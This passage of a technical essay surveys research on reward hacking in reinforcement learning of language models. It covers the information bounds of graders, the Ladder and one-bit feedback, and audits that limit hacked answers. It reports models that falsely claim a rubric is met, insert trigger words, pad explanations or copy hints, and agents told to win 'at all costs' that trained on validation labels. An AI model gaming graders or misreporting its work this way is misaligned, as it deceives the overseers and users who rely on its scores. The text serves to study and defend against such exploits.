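The guarantee based on counting transcripts requires about 139 hidden items per bit for a tolerance of 5 points. Applied to every reward, it requires about 44 million hidden items for the MATH run and about 735 million for R1-Zero, which had some 200,000 questions.

A developer can get a smaller number by counting the bits in the final update instead of the rewards that led to it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for a model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained a teacher with an ordinary adapter and about 100,000 graded episodes. They then trained a student to imitate it using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The compressed update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, depending on the subject. Their theorem places no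 restriction on how the search was done. With C bits in the update, m training prompts and n sampled answers per prompt, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the training accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) · √((C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

With 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts per subject, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. A standard adapter's update was too large to give a useful guarantee.

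The table applies the same simple formula, with a 5% risk of failure, to each way of counting.

| What is counted | Bits | Hidden items for a 5-point guarantee | Items in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, every reward | 5.3 million | 735 million | about 200,000 |
| MATH run, every reward | 320,000 | 44 million | about 10,000 |
| MATH run, one right answer per problem | 50,000 | 7 million | about 10,000 |
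| Zhu and colleagues' mathematics student | 7,726 | 1.1 million | 456,285 |
| Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters | 208 | 30,000 | 7,500 |

None of the runs has enough items for a 5-point guarantee. The mathematics student comes nearest, with a guarantee of about 8 points by this formula. With 7,500 problems, a 208-bit update has a guarantee of about 10 points if everything else about the adapter was fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues' settings imply that one run of each training phase used 12,800 prompts, so most of the 456,285 mathematics prompts were not used in training. Their result is less of an achievement than it looks, because an ordinary accuracy test on a few thousand of the unused prompts would give a tighter guarantee.

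The rows that count rewards fit reinforcement learning imperfectly because they assume that the hidden set influences the model only through the grader's answers. The model also reads every question, and its responses shape the gradient. Counting the final update avoids this problem, because the update contains anything the model learned from the questions.

In the leaderboard setting, each score is an average over the whole hidden set, whereas a reinforcement-learning episode usually queries the grader of one task, and its reward contains no direct information about the hidden answers to the others. The guarantee still concerns the average, so it can hold even if a model has memorised some answers. Memorising 100 of 10,000 hidden answers would raise the model's average score by at most one percentage point, well within the tolerance. Determining whether rewards can reveal a particular answer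 requires a separate calculation.

### Guessing a hidden answer

If a model guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, a group of 16 episodes has a 99% chance of including the right answer. About a quarter of the guesses will be right, so each correct guess gets a large positive advantage, and the update makes that option more likely the next time the question comes up. The answer contains only 2 bits, and one group is usually enough to find it.

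If the answer were a random six-digit number, it would contain about 20 bits, and a guess would be right once in a million attempts. R1-Zero had about 26 attempts per question. At that rate, a run with 200,000 such questions would produce about five correct guesses on average. Nearly every group would contain only wrong answers and so produce no update. Supervised fine-tuning would show the model the whole number on the first pass.

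The protection depends on the grader marking the number as a whole. If it marked each digit separately, an agent could submit 000000, 111111 and so on up to 888888, and after nine submissions it would know every digit.

Tan and colleagues measured how much of this information ends up in the weights. They trained the same 2.2-million-parameter adapter on a small Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. Both methods made three passes over 2,000 prompts, and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt on each pass, for a total of 48,000 episodes. They measured storage by code length. An answer that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode. If training raises that probability to 1/2, the answer takes 1 bit, so the adapter has saved 2 bits.

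The first task was adding three-digit numbers, which the untrained model did correctly 77% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both raised this to about 94%. To separate memorisation from skill, Tan and colleagues compared the bits saved on training sums with those saved on unseen sums, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO about 57.

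GRPO's 57 bits are far fewer than the 48,000 that its rewards could have carried, but the two figures measure different things. The 57 bits exclude everything the model learned about addition in general. They also don't have to come from the grader, because the model wrote the full answer in each rewarded sample, and the reward reinforced the whole text. The model sampled most of the correct sums many times. The one-bit limit applies to information from the grader, so a model can still memorise answers that it already tends to produce.

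The second task tested whether the model could learn answers it had no way to work out. Among questions about made-up personnel records, Tan and colleagues planted secrets that appeared only in the training targets. Some were two-digit codes (6.6 bits each), planted up to 64 times each, and others were eight-digit identifiers (26.4 bits each), planted up to 16 times. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the codes and 60% of those in the identifiers, while GRPO stored none of either.

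The model never guessed an eight-digit identifier. For each code planted 64 times, it made 1,536 guesses and got between 0 and 10 right. Even the code it guessed correctly ten times became only slightly more probable, taking 0.48 fewer bits to encode. On average, the codes planted 64 times still took 8.9 bits to encode, more than the 6.6 bits of a uniform guess. An agent that could read the same rewards would have known the code after one correct guess.

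The experiment covers one small model and two synthetic tasks. Tan and colleagues expect that GRPO could store more with longer training or with answers the model samples more often. Four-option questions are a likely example, since a model that guesses at random picks the right answer a quarter of the time.

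## Why exploiting a flawed grader takes little information

Tan and colleagues' model never learned the planted identifiers, partly because correctly guessing the identifier for one record did not help it guess any other. A grader flaw is often much easier to learn because one behaviour, such as listing the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles, can earn reward on many tasks.

### Ten bits for an exploit

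This argument follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. The guarantees from counting transcripts, adding noise or measuring description length limit only the gap between the score and the fresh score. A flaw in the grader affects the fresh score too, so allowing fewer queries or enlarging the hidden set does not remove the flaw.

Exploiting a flawed grader and memorising its hidden labels also take different amounts of information. Suppose a model knows 1,000 strategies that might fool a grader, and one of them works. Identifying the one that works takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many tests the grader holds. The information needed for memorising grows with the size of the hidden set. To get a fraction f of n evenly split yes/no labels right without any skill at the task, an optimiser needs about n · (1 − H(f)) bits, where H is the binary entropy function, which also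 limits the information in a pass/fail reward.

| Hidden yes/no labels | Bits to get 60% right | Bits to get all right | Bits to pick one of 1,000 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 116 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

With 100 labels, memorising a few takes less information than the exploit. With 4,000 labels, gaining ten points by memorising takes more than ten times as much information as the exploit, which may earn full marks.

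The guarantee also applies to exploits. With 1,000 strategies to choose from and 4,000 hidden items, the chosen strategy's hidden score is within 3.6 points of its score on fresh items, at 95% confidence. An exploit that passes every hidden item would therefore pass at least 96% of fresh ones. The theorem is correct, but here it guarantees only that the exploit is reliable.

Some flaws take more information to exploit. If every task has its own weakness, the model needs a separate trick for each, and 1,000 tasks with 1,000 candidate tricks apiece take about 10,000 bits. The weak MBPP test suites that Zhang studied seem closer to this case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that those suites inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on held-out tests, and that the amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over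 800 training steps. The survey concludes overall that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

### Finding an exploit

An exploit that takes few bits to describe can still take many attempts to find. If each attempt independently has a chance p of containing the exploit, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is

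1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.5% |

The last column uses the number of attempts in R1-Zero's training run. With only 500 attempts, the chance of the one-in-a-million exploit appearing would fall from near certainty to 1 in 2,000, but the 1-in-100 exploit would still almost certainly appear. Limiting queries therefore protects mainly against rare exploits, and the cut has to be drastic. With a tenth of R1-Zero's attempts, the rarest exploit in the table would still have a 41% chance of appearing.

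N is the total number of attempts across all tasks where the exploit works. R1-Zero made about 26 attempts per question, and only those attempts could have found a hidden answer specific to that question. Any of its 5.3 million attempts could have found an exploit that works on every question.

The formula treats p as constant, but p depends on the model and on how hard it searches. Helff and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 1,000 train puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort. It never listed trains instead of finding a rule at low effort, but did so 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high effort. More reasoning lets a model consider more strategies within one attempt, so a limit on submissions doesn't fully limit the search. Training also changes p. Olmo-3-32B, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, produced no such lists on the same puzzles, while a version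 with longer reinforcement learning produced 13, a small increase but in the direction the formula predicts.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training environment whose developers add known biases to a judge model, such as a preference for responses that praise themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another study they review, training against a judge that returned only yes or no collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. One-bit feedback was therefore enough for the model to learn this exploit, although whether it did so in a given run depended on chance.

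### Keeping an exploit

In agent search, one success can be enough. The loop saves the highest-scoring solution, so an exploit stays in it until something scores better.

In reinforcement learning, training also has to make the exploit more probable. If one answer in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1.7 each when four pass, so training strongly reinforces the first success. That may still not be enough. Tan and colleagues' model guessed the hidden code ten times but barely learned it. A general exploit is more likely to be learned, because training can reinforce it on every task where it works.

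Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested when this happens. Their models solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The grader checked the answer correctly but also accepted any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but when it was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a grader without the flaw.

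The difference comes from whether the exploit replaces the arithmetic. Opening with "Certainly" doesn't interfere with it, but once nearly every response passes, the rewards in a group are all the same and learning stops. Writing imaginary code takes the place of the arithmetic, so each reward for it also makes correct working less likely. Random errors in the grader's verdicts mostly just slowed learning, because no behaviour could make them more likely.

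According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the damage from a trigger word roughly followed the product of how often the model used the word before training and the reward advantage of responses that contained it. The model never exploited a word that the grader rewarded only half the time. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so a low error rate measured before training is weak reassurance.

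*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's starting habits matter. The models in the study trained on science questions, and a judge scored each answer against a rubric they could not see. One model first learned to imitate answers that a teacher had written with the rubric in view. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without supplying the content. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution (a formula from statistical physics), it said that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks.

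After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this model's responses for such claims. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time telling it not to give credit for claims alone, and the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model had instead prepared by writing its own answers while a teacher that could see the rubric guided its choice of each next word. After the same number of steps, only 1.7% of its responses contained such claims, and regrading lowered its average from 0.894 to 0.889.

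Both models faced the same flaw in the same judge, and hiding the rubric did not protect the judge in either case. Claiming success requires no knowledge of any particular criterion, so the first model could use the same few sentences on every question. A short change to the judge's instructions removed most of the false credit.

Helff and colleagues made a similar comparison during training. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy's checker tested answers on the trains as given, while the other's renamed the trains first. The first copy's reward was about the same under both checks until about step 250. Then the reward it was training on kept rising while its reward under renaming levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. The copy trained with renaming never developed a gap. The setups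 differed only in the checker, so the flaw caused the difference, not the number of queries.

Their tests of released models gave mixed results. GPT-5-nano listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, the larger GPT-5 did so on one, and models without this kind of training never did. Two Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning never did either, so such training can lead to the habit but does not always.

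### Measuring the flaw on fresh cases

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute true quality exactly, while most studies can only estimate it. A model has to explain why an access policy, which is a list of rules, allowed or blocked a software agent's action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible cases. A program can check them all to find which features determine a given decision. A good explanation cites those features and few others.

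The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several degraded graders, while the exact grader scored every response without influencing training. One degraded grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant features never lowers that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough.

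| Grader used in training | True quality on 96 held-out cases |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.731 |
| Exact grader, two runs | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficient features only, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Allow/block decision only | 0.714 |
| Outdated policy with one rule missing, two runs | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| 15% random errors in reading each feature, two runs | 0.678 and 0.648 |

In the run that ended at a true quality of 0.667, the degraded grader scored the same explanations at 0.940. The held-out cases came from policies the model had never trained on, so 0.940 estimates the fresh score. Almost all of the 27-point gap is therefore the difference between the fresh score and true quality, and a developer who checked the model on new cases with the same grader would have seen nothing wrong.

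The other rows show that a flaw does little harm unless it changes the ranking of responses. The outdated policy gave wrong scores but still usually ranked good explanations above bad ones, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking. The grader that checked only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance. Nearly every response had the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

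Random errors did almost as much damage as the padding exploit when the grader had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, which affects about 80% of responses. Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each grader ranked the worse of two explanations first. Relative to this error rate, graders that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too harshly. Generous errors can reward bad behaviour that the model can learn, whereas harsh errors mostly waste good attempts.

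The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The grader that checked only for sufficient features lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why. With one small model, the damage became clear only after they improved its starting ability, which suggests that a model must be competent enough to use an exploit.

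### How accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues analyse mathematically what happens once a model has begun to produce both correct answers and hacks, their term for wrong answers that the grader accepts. Let a be the share of all responses that the grader accepts, and let q, the hacked share, be the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then a · (1 − q).

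Training raises a and is indifferent to q, because the grader gives a correct answer and a hack the same reward. Suppose a rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 30% to 45%. The average reward has gone up by ten points, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 42% to 38.5%. In general, correctness falls whenever

a · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of a)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from accepting more responses.

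To find out what drives q, they take three directions in the space of the model's weights. Moving along c most rapidly raises the log-probability of correct answers, h does the same for hacks and r for rejected answers. The odds of a hack among accepted responses are q/(1 − q), and during training their logarithm changes at the rate

a(1 − a) · [(h − c) · (c − r) + q · ‖h − c‖²]

The first term in the square brackets is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, a model that learns to format its answers properly might also make its hacks more convincing. The term can also be negative, in which case learning the task works against hacking.

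The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

In a simulation with a small set of possible responses, the leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at 4q. The hacked share therefore grew at first only if it started above 25%. The runs used the same grader and differed only in their starting mix. When the hacked share started at 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

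The analysis assumes that the grader never changes and never rejects a correct answer. It also replaces ordinary training steps with gradient flow, which moves the model smoothly along the exact gradient and so removes the randomness of sampling. The growth condition applies only at one moment, because the three directions change as the model does.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Under the same assumptions about the grader, Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, identify the grader's errors from its verdicts, even with a record of every question, response, verdict, gradient and weight.

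Suppose the same grader is used in two worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training starts from the same model and uses the same random choices in both worlds, so the first response is the same, and so are the grader's verdict, the model update and the next response. The two training records therefore stay identical however long training continues. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

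Even a monitor that knows hacks exist can't tell from the record which accepted responses are hacks. There could be a third world in which every accepted response that was correct in the second is wrong, and vice versa. The record would again be the same, so any verdict the monitor gives on an accepted response is wrong in one of the two worlds. Its worst-case error rate is therefore at least one half.

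The same swap shows that no change to training based only on the record can be guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct answers rarer. Any such change has the same effect on the model in both worlds, so if it reduces hacks in one, it reduces correct answers in the other. This applies to common safeguards such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much the model changes regardless of whether the change is for the better.

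More queries to the same grader cannot help, because it returns the same verdicts in both worlds. The proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness, but real monitors usually know something about the task. For example, anyone who knows what a derivation is can see that the Boltzmann answer doesn't contain one. The proofs show that this kind of information, from outside the grader, is necessary.

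### Audits as extra information

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct. The simplest correction then adjusts the weights to make the hacks found in the audit less probable. But correct answers and hacks share the same weights, so this can make correct answers less probable too.

Their method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the adjustment that would change the acceptance rate. Acceptance then keeps growing at the rate that ordinary training would give it at that moment. Since accepted responses are either correct or hacks, whatever the correction takes away from hacks goes to correct answers. If the audits cover all the hacks the model produces, the hacked share at time t is at most

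e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness, and D is an upper limit on the pressure that leakage and bias create towards hacks. The effect of the starting share q(0) fades, but some hacking can remain if the pressure persists. A stronger or more effective correction reduces the amount that remains.

The researchers tested the method on a language model with 500 million parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a 12-digit answer, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Every question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass with a wrong answer by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Each run then used just 320 graded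 responses.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Average number of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

With GRPO alone, 320 one-bit verdicts were enough to make the model copy the hint almost every time. With 72 audits, it almost always solved the task instead. The projection mattered less than the audits. With full auditing, the simpler correction reached slightly higher final accuracy (98.4%) than the projected version, but it improved more slowly. After five rounds, its accuracy on a separate set of questions was 65.6%, compared with 85.0% for the projected version.

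The experiment made auditing easy in two ways: the audit labels were always right, and the hack was common from the start, at 39% of all responses. The guarantee does not cover audits with systematic errors, which a model could learn to exploit. The discovery formula also applies to auditors, with q in place of p. If hacks make up 1% of accepted responses, 72 random audits have about a 52% chance of catching at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is about 7%.

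## Replacing scores with one-bit or thresholded feedback

Coarser feedback removes detail from the grader's answers, whereas audits add information that the grader lacks. This can protect a hidden sample through thousands of submissions from an agent, but a reinforcement-learning run issues so many rewards that even one bit per reward reveals too much about the sample. Coarser feedback also does little against an exploit, which may need only a single "pass".

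### The Ladder

An entrant in a machine-learning competition mostly wants to know the best score so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to report that and nothing else. The organiser chooses a step size η, and for each submission the Ladder does the following:

1. It computes the submission's score on the hidden set.
2. It compares this score with the best score it has reported so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than η, it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
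4. Otherwise it reports the old best again.

If the step is one point and the reported best is 80%, the grader returns 80% for a submission that scores 80.7% and also for one that scores 62%. It returns 82% for a submission that scores 81.6%.

The reported best can rise only about 1/η times on a scale from 0 to 1. Every other answer repeats the one before it, so a list of the improvements is enough to reconstruct the whole transcript. After t submissions, that list takes at most

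B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits

Blum and Hardt measure the gap between the reported best and the best fresh score of any submission so far. By the description-length theorem, the chance that this gap exceeds ε + η is at most

2 · 2^B · exp(−2ε²n)

The bound includes the extra η because the Ladder ignores any improvement smaller than a step. With 100,000 hidden items, a step of 5 points and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 8.6 points after 1,000 submissions and about 9.5 points after a million. It would guarantee nothing if the grader instead gave an unrestricted yes or no to each of the million submissions.

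With the best choice of η, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many hidden items. The Ladder avoids the general limit of about n² queries because it gives no estimate for a submission that does not beat the best so far.

A fixed step is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also built a version that calculates the step from the submissions. A new submission must beat the best so far by at least s/√n, where n is the number of hidden items and s is the standard deviation, across those items, of the difference between the two submissions' errors. With 4,000 hidden labels, the required gain is about 0.5 percentage points for a submission that differs from the best on 10% of items, and about 1.1 points for one that differs on half. Blum and Hardt call this rule mainly heuristic because the significance test behind it assumes that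 submissions don't depend on the hidden set.

Blum and Hardt tried the self-adjusting version against a boosting attack that keeps only the random lists that set a new best. Each new best makes the next one less likely, so the attacker collects few useful lists. The reported score stayed within the error expected from picking the luckiest random list. For 1,000 lists and 4,000 labels, that error is about 2.6 points, while the attack gains 11 points from exact scores. When they reran the 1,785 submissions from Kaggle's photograph competition with this version, the rankings hardly changed.

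*Climbing a shaky ladder* describes how an attacker can keep getting new scores from the Ladder. An attacker who already knows some of the labels, because part of the test is easy, can get those wrong on purpose at first and then correct a few more with each submission. Each submission beats the last, so the Ladder keeps reporting scores, and each score also reflects how well the attacker's random guesses on the other labels did. An honest agent that improves in many small steps also gets many scores from the Ladder.

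The paper's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. Its error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items, instead of eight times as many at the n^(−1/3) rate. The paper also proves that this gain requires the noise, because a leaderboard whose reports stay within 1/(2√n) of the actual hidden-set score can't beat the n^(−1/3) rate.

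### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues reduce each answer to "improved" or "not improved", with no score. The first submission always counts as an improvement. If there are j improvements in T submissions, the positions of the other j − 1 among the remaining T − 1 submissions determine the whole transcript. The number of possible transcripts is therefore C(T − 1, j − 1), the number of ways to choose j − 1 things from T − 1. The guaranteed error at the j-th improvement is

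√(ln(2 · C(T − 1, j − 1)/δⱼ)/(2n))

where δⱼ is that improvement's share of the permitted failure probability. Bertran and colleagues work through a case with 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 hidden items and a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally.

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
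| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Fifty unrestricted one-bit answers would give an error of 6.2 points. Limiting the number of improvements makes a much larger difference in a long search. For a million submissions with at most seven improvements, about 16,400 hidden items are enough for a 5-point guarantee, compared with 139 million if improvements are unlimited. Allowing 100 improvements raises that number to about 203,000. The developer has to fix the limits on submissions and improvements in advance and stop the run when it reaches either one.

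*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) applies the same idea to scientific hypotheses. The analyst explores one part of the data freely and tests hypotheses on the other part, learning only whether each one passed. If each test has a false-positive probability of at most p, and the analyst stops after k confirmed hypotheses, the chance of confirming any false hypothesis in s attempts is at most s^k · p. For 1,000 attempts and one confirmation, tests with p = 0.00005 keep this chance at or below 5%. For three confirmations, the same limit requires p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Since p usually falls exponentially as the sample grows, the hidden set only has to grow in proportion to k · log s.

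They use a thought experiment to explain why rejections reveal so little. An analyst who plans to stop at the first success could imagine that each hypothesis fails, think of the next one, and write out the whole list before touching the hidden data. A real "no" then adds nothing to what the analyst had already imagined. In practice nobody would invent hypotheses they may never need, so the real answers save effort. Thresholdout, by contrast, uses up some of its budget on every overfitted submission.

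### Research agents with one-bit feedback

These guarantees are useful only if an agent can still make progress with so little feedback. Bertran and colleagues tested this on eight data sets. The tasks were to predict incomes from census records, classify synthetic gene-expression data, classify sentences by sentiment, classify images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, remove noise from CIFAR-100 images, predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and model text from Wikipedia. The hidden validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except for the text task, which had 5 million tokens.

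In each run, an agent built on Claude Opus edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it. In some runs the agent received the numerical validation score, and in others only the one-bit answer, with three runs of each kind per data set. On separate holdout data, the agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those given scores on all eight data sets. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect from a yes-or-no answer.

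For the five classification tasks, they also calculated guarantees with a formula that gives tighter margins when accuracy is high. On CIFAR-10, where the last model got about 94% right, this narrowed the margin from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below the measured accuracy and 2.0 above it. Across the five tasks, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

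The result is less general than it sounds because these agents had another source of feedback. On most tasks, they had at least 20,000 labelled training examples and could measure a model's progress on those. Wen and colleagues' agents had no true labels and would have depended on the hidden grader for almost all their feedback.

Bertran and colleagues also ran their reproduction test, in which fresh agents work from a short summary of the winning strategy, on all eight data sets, with the searching agents receiving full numerical scores. With 32-token summaries, the fresh agents came within 5% (relative) of the original's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The count was the same with 64-token summaries. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

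Bertran and colleagues gave fresh agents a blank summary on six data sets. These agents performed about as well as the searching agent's first attempt and never reached its later results, so the summaries did carry information.

The formal guarantee for a 32-token summary is much weaker than this agreement suggests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the summary could be any of about 10¹⁶⁰ strings, so the guarantee only limits the error to about 19 points with 5,000 hidden items and 6 points with 50,000. Bertran and colleagues accept that this bound is loose, because it counts every possible string and the agents used only a small set of conventional machine-learning terms. The argument also depends on Claude not having memorised the validation data before the experiment. They think memorisation is unlikely because the agents improved gradually and very short summaries failed, but most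 of the data sets are public.

### Catching overfitted work, and missing exploits

If a high score comes from quirks of the validation set, a fresh agent given a short summary should fail to reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the agents they had told to maximise the validation score at all costs. They let these agents read the validation examples, shrank some of the validation sets (to 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet), and added wrong labels to some. The agents soon began to train on the validation data.

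Bertran and colleagues had fresh agents try to reproduce the results from 128-token summaries, and flagged a checkpoint whenever its original validation result was more than 5% better than the reproduction's. They flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the 64 others.

This overfitting was blatant, and the agents did it by reading labels rather than inferring them from scores. The ordinary runs showed no overfitting, so the experiment does not show how well the test would detect a milder case. By design, a false gain below the 5% threshold would pass.

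More basically, an exploit would pass because a short summary is enough to reproduce it. The short-list program can be described in one sentence, and a fresh agent could write it from that sentence without seeing any hidden tests and score 100% again. The same goes for telling a judge that the answer meets all the criteria, or for submitting the most frequent answer to each mathematics question. Reproducing a score from a short summary is evidence that the score will hold up on fresh tests from the same grader, but an exploit's score would hold up on those tests too.

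The lookup program is harder to summarise, because the summary has to list which 50 of the 10,000 bins hold "yes". That takes about 450 bits, or at least 28 tokens with a perfect code and a vocabulary of 100,000. A 128-token summary could hold the list if the agents found a compact way to write it, so 100 hidden tests are too few for this check. With 4,000 evenly split yes/no labels, a complete list of answers would take at least 241 tokens.

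### Pass/fail rewards by the million

R1-Zero's accuracy reward was already one bit, but the run issued about 5.3 million of these rewards. The Ladder's method of limiting feedback to new records would not suit such a run, because nearly every GRPO group would contain 16 zero rewards and give the model nothing to learn from.

A developer can still use a threshold, round the scores or grade fewer episodes. To compare these options, suppose each answer is a program, the grader runs 100 hidden tests on it, and scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column below gives the number of episodes needed to detect the same small rise in the average score, relative to the number needed with exact percentages.

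| Reward | Most bits per episode | Most bits in 5.3 million episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact percentage | 6.7 | 35 million | 1 |
| Rounded to the nearest 10 points | 3.5 | 18 million | 1.02 |
| Pass mark that half the attempts reach | 1 | 5.3 million | 1.6 |
| Pass mark that 10% reach | 0.47 | 2.5 million | 2.9 |
| Pass mark that 1% reach | 0.08 | 0.4 million | 14 |
| Pass mark that half reach, one episode in ten graded | 0.1 | 0.5 million | 16 |

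Rounding the percentages halves the number of bits the grader reveals, with almost no effect on learning. A pass mark in the middle of the range cuts the bits to about a seventh, but the same amount of learning then takes 1.6 times as many episodes. If the developer extends the run to compensate, the grader reveals about a quarter as many bits in total as it would with exact percentages. A very high pass mark saves more bits, but most groups of answers then contain no pass.

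Grading one episode in ten and leaving the rest out of the update is equivalent to a run a tenth as long, except that the developer still has to generate the ungraded episodes. If those episodes count as failures instead, a correct answer usually gets no reward. At a true pass rate of 50%, each episode then provides about 0.05 bits of information about correctness instead of 0.1, and 44% of groups of 16 episodes contain only zero rewards.

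None of these savings is close to what the guarantee requires. With R1-Zero's roughly 200,000 questions and a tolerance of 5 points, the guarantee covers about 1,440 one-bit rewards, which is less than three training steps' worth out of 10,400. Every row of the table also leaves far more than the ten bits needed to pick one exploit out of 1,000.

Coarser rewards could still discourage exploits by changing which behaviours are rewarded. Suppose a flattering tone adds half a point to every score from a judge that marks out of ten. The tone always increases a numerical reward, but it increases a pass/fail reward only when it lifts an answer over the pass mark. GRPO makes this difference smaller by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and half the answers pass, flattery raises the reward by an average of 0.25 standard deviations under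 the numerical reward and 0.20 under pass/fail. The incentive for a genuine half-point improvement shrinks by the same amount. A threshold favours honest work only if the exploit is less effective than honest work at getting answers over it.

### Experiments with coarser and capped rewards

Few experiments change only how finely a grader reports its verdict. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, comparing two rewards for reducing factual errors. The binary reward is 1 if a verifier model finds no contradiction between an answer and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. The other reward, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims and returns the fraction that the documents support. Both rewards reduced errors in Qwen3-8B, but VeriScore also made its general answers worse, as measured by AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares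 chatbot responses.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Trained with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
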